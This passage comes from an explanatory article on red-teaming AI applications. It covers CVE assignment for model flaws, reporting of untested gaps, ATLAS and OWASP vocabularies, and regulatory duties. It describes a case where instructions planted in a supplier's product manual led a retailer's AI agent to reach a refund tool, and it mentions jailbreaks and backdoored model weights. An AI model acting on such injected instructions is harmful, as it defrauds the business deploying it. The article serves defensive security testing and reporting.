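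Both records are about applications, and NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs almost always belong there. It compares a model to a database behind a web page vulnerable to SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passes it unchecked queries. Before assigning a CVE to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users fix it. It expects both answers to be no in nearly every case, because jailbreaks and extraction affect models in general.

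NVIDIA's one exception is a model with a deliberate backdoor. The poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and remove, although even then NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks are often the better remedy.

NVIDIA has an interest in the rule, because it publishes models and would avoid some embarrassing records. It does accept CVEs for its other software, and heise online's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software* lists several from August 2025 for its AI frameworks. The CVE programme's working group on AI takes a similar view to NVIDIA's. The CVE Board (2025) minutes record the group's position that most problems arise in applications of models. *No CVE, No Problem*, an account by the security vendor Zafran, says that the group thinks injections would generally qualify for a CVE only if they expose personal data or hidden functions, and not if they merely evade a detector.

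NVIDIA's argument is weakest for a jailbreak that works on one model version and that the developer removes in the next. Such a flaw is specific and fixable, and a common name for it would help everyone who builds on the old version. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate process for flaws in models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security.

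A CVE record also doesn't establish whether to fix a vulnerability first, only that it exists, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026). Another speaker, Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, wanted records to show how flaws combine. The retailer's finding is such a combination, since it required an unchecked upload, a search result and a refund tool without its own rule.

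The team could still give the weakness a CWE number, but CWE-1427, the obvious choice, may not fit. It covers the failure to neutralise input used in a model's prompt, and according to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, a different entry may be needed when the prompt includes a source that the developer should not have trusted. The retailer trusted its suppliers' uploads, so the report should describe the cause in words.

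### What the team did not test

The engagement does not go entirely to plan because the test system's file converter breaks on day 4 and automated conversations take longer than expected. The report lists the resulting gaps directly after the findings, where a manager who reads only the first pages will see them.

| Gap | Reason | What the retailer should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in attachments | The file converter broke | This route to the refund tool is untested; test it first |
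| Conversations of more than five messages | Lack of time | Resistance to single emails says little about long exchanges |
| Emails in other languages | Not in the agreed scope | The model and its filters may behave differently |
| Dangerous product advice | 300 of 3,000 conversations completed | No failure appeared, but the true rate could be about 1% |
| Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000) | The model's provider forbade it | The cost of a flood of emails is unknown |
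| False entries in the warehouse's records | The fix made them important after testing began | Anyone who can add a return can still obtain a refund |

OWASP AI Exchange states that "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety". The attachments are an untested ingestion path, so a report that mentioned only the successful attacks would leave the retailer to assume that attachments were safe.

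Each gap needs a stated reason, because different reasons lead to different decisions. The retailer can repair the converter and book another two days, but it would have to negotiate with the provider about heavy traffic. The last row is there because the new rule gives fraudsters a reason to tamper with the warehouse's records, which they had no need to do before the fix.

### Filled boxes and blank ones

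Security teams often present coverage as a matrix, with tactics across the top and techniques below them, coloured green once tested. Managers can easily mistake a mostly green page for proof of security. At the retailer, the box for indirect prompt injection would turn green after a single failed attempt through a delivery note, even though an attempt through the manual succeeded and the attachments were untested. The matrix also has no box for attacks that MITRE has not yet listed.

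Defenders of frameworks reply that people overlook more without a list. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, says that organisations without a shared vocabulary often miss security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS as a remedy. A public catalogue lets the client see and ask about each entry the team left blank, including risks the team might have forgotten to put on a list of its own.

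This reply is sound only if the report shows the blank boxes. The team should print the full list it selected and distinguish between techniques that do not apply, those it did not test and those that failed. It should also replace each colour with the inputs it tried and the number of attempts. An entry such as "Indirect injection: manuals 12 of 200, delivery notes 0 of 200, attachments not tested" takes up little more space than a green square and makes clear that the result was not clean.

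Neither Thoughtworks nor NVIDIA compares red teams that used a framework with teams that did not, so their evidence does not show whether frameworks help teams find more flaws. Thoughtworks relies on its own experience, and NVIDIA supports its kill chain with a worked example. A fair trial would give similar teams the same agent with the same planted flaws, let only some teams use ATLAS or the kill chain, and count the flaws each team found. It should include some flaws that the frameworks do not cover, in case using a framework makes testers less likely to look beyond it.

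### Other vocabularies a client may ask for

Many clients know OWASP's lists better than ATLAS. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) ranks the main risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means a system has more power to act than it should. The retailer's finding falls under prompt injection and excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026) that this edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency.

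The OWASP list is useful for a summary to management, but its categories are risks rather than steps, so a team cannot plan an attack path from it. Its mappings to ATLAS save the team some translation. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also published a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025).

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and runtime behaviour. The retailer's engagement covered parts of the last three but did not test the model on its own. A newer manual from the same project sets out an eight-phase method, so a client that asks for "an OWASP red team" should say which document it means.

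In the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST, the poisoned manual would be an indirect prompt injection by someone who controls content that the system retrieves. This label is useful to a client that wants to compare its results with research, where such terms are common, but the retailer's developers could not use it to identify which step to block.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the largest and most capable ones) to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty falls on the company that provides the model, so a retailer that only rents one does not take on the duty by connecting the model to a refund tool. But the provider's tests cannot replace the retailer's, because the provider has never seen the supplier portal.
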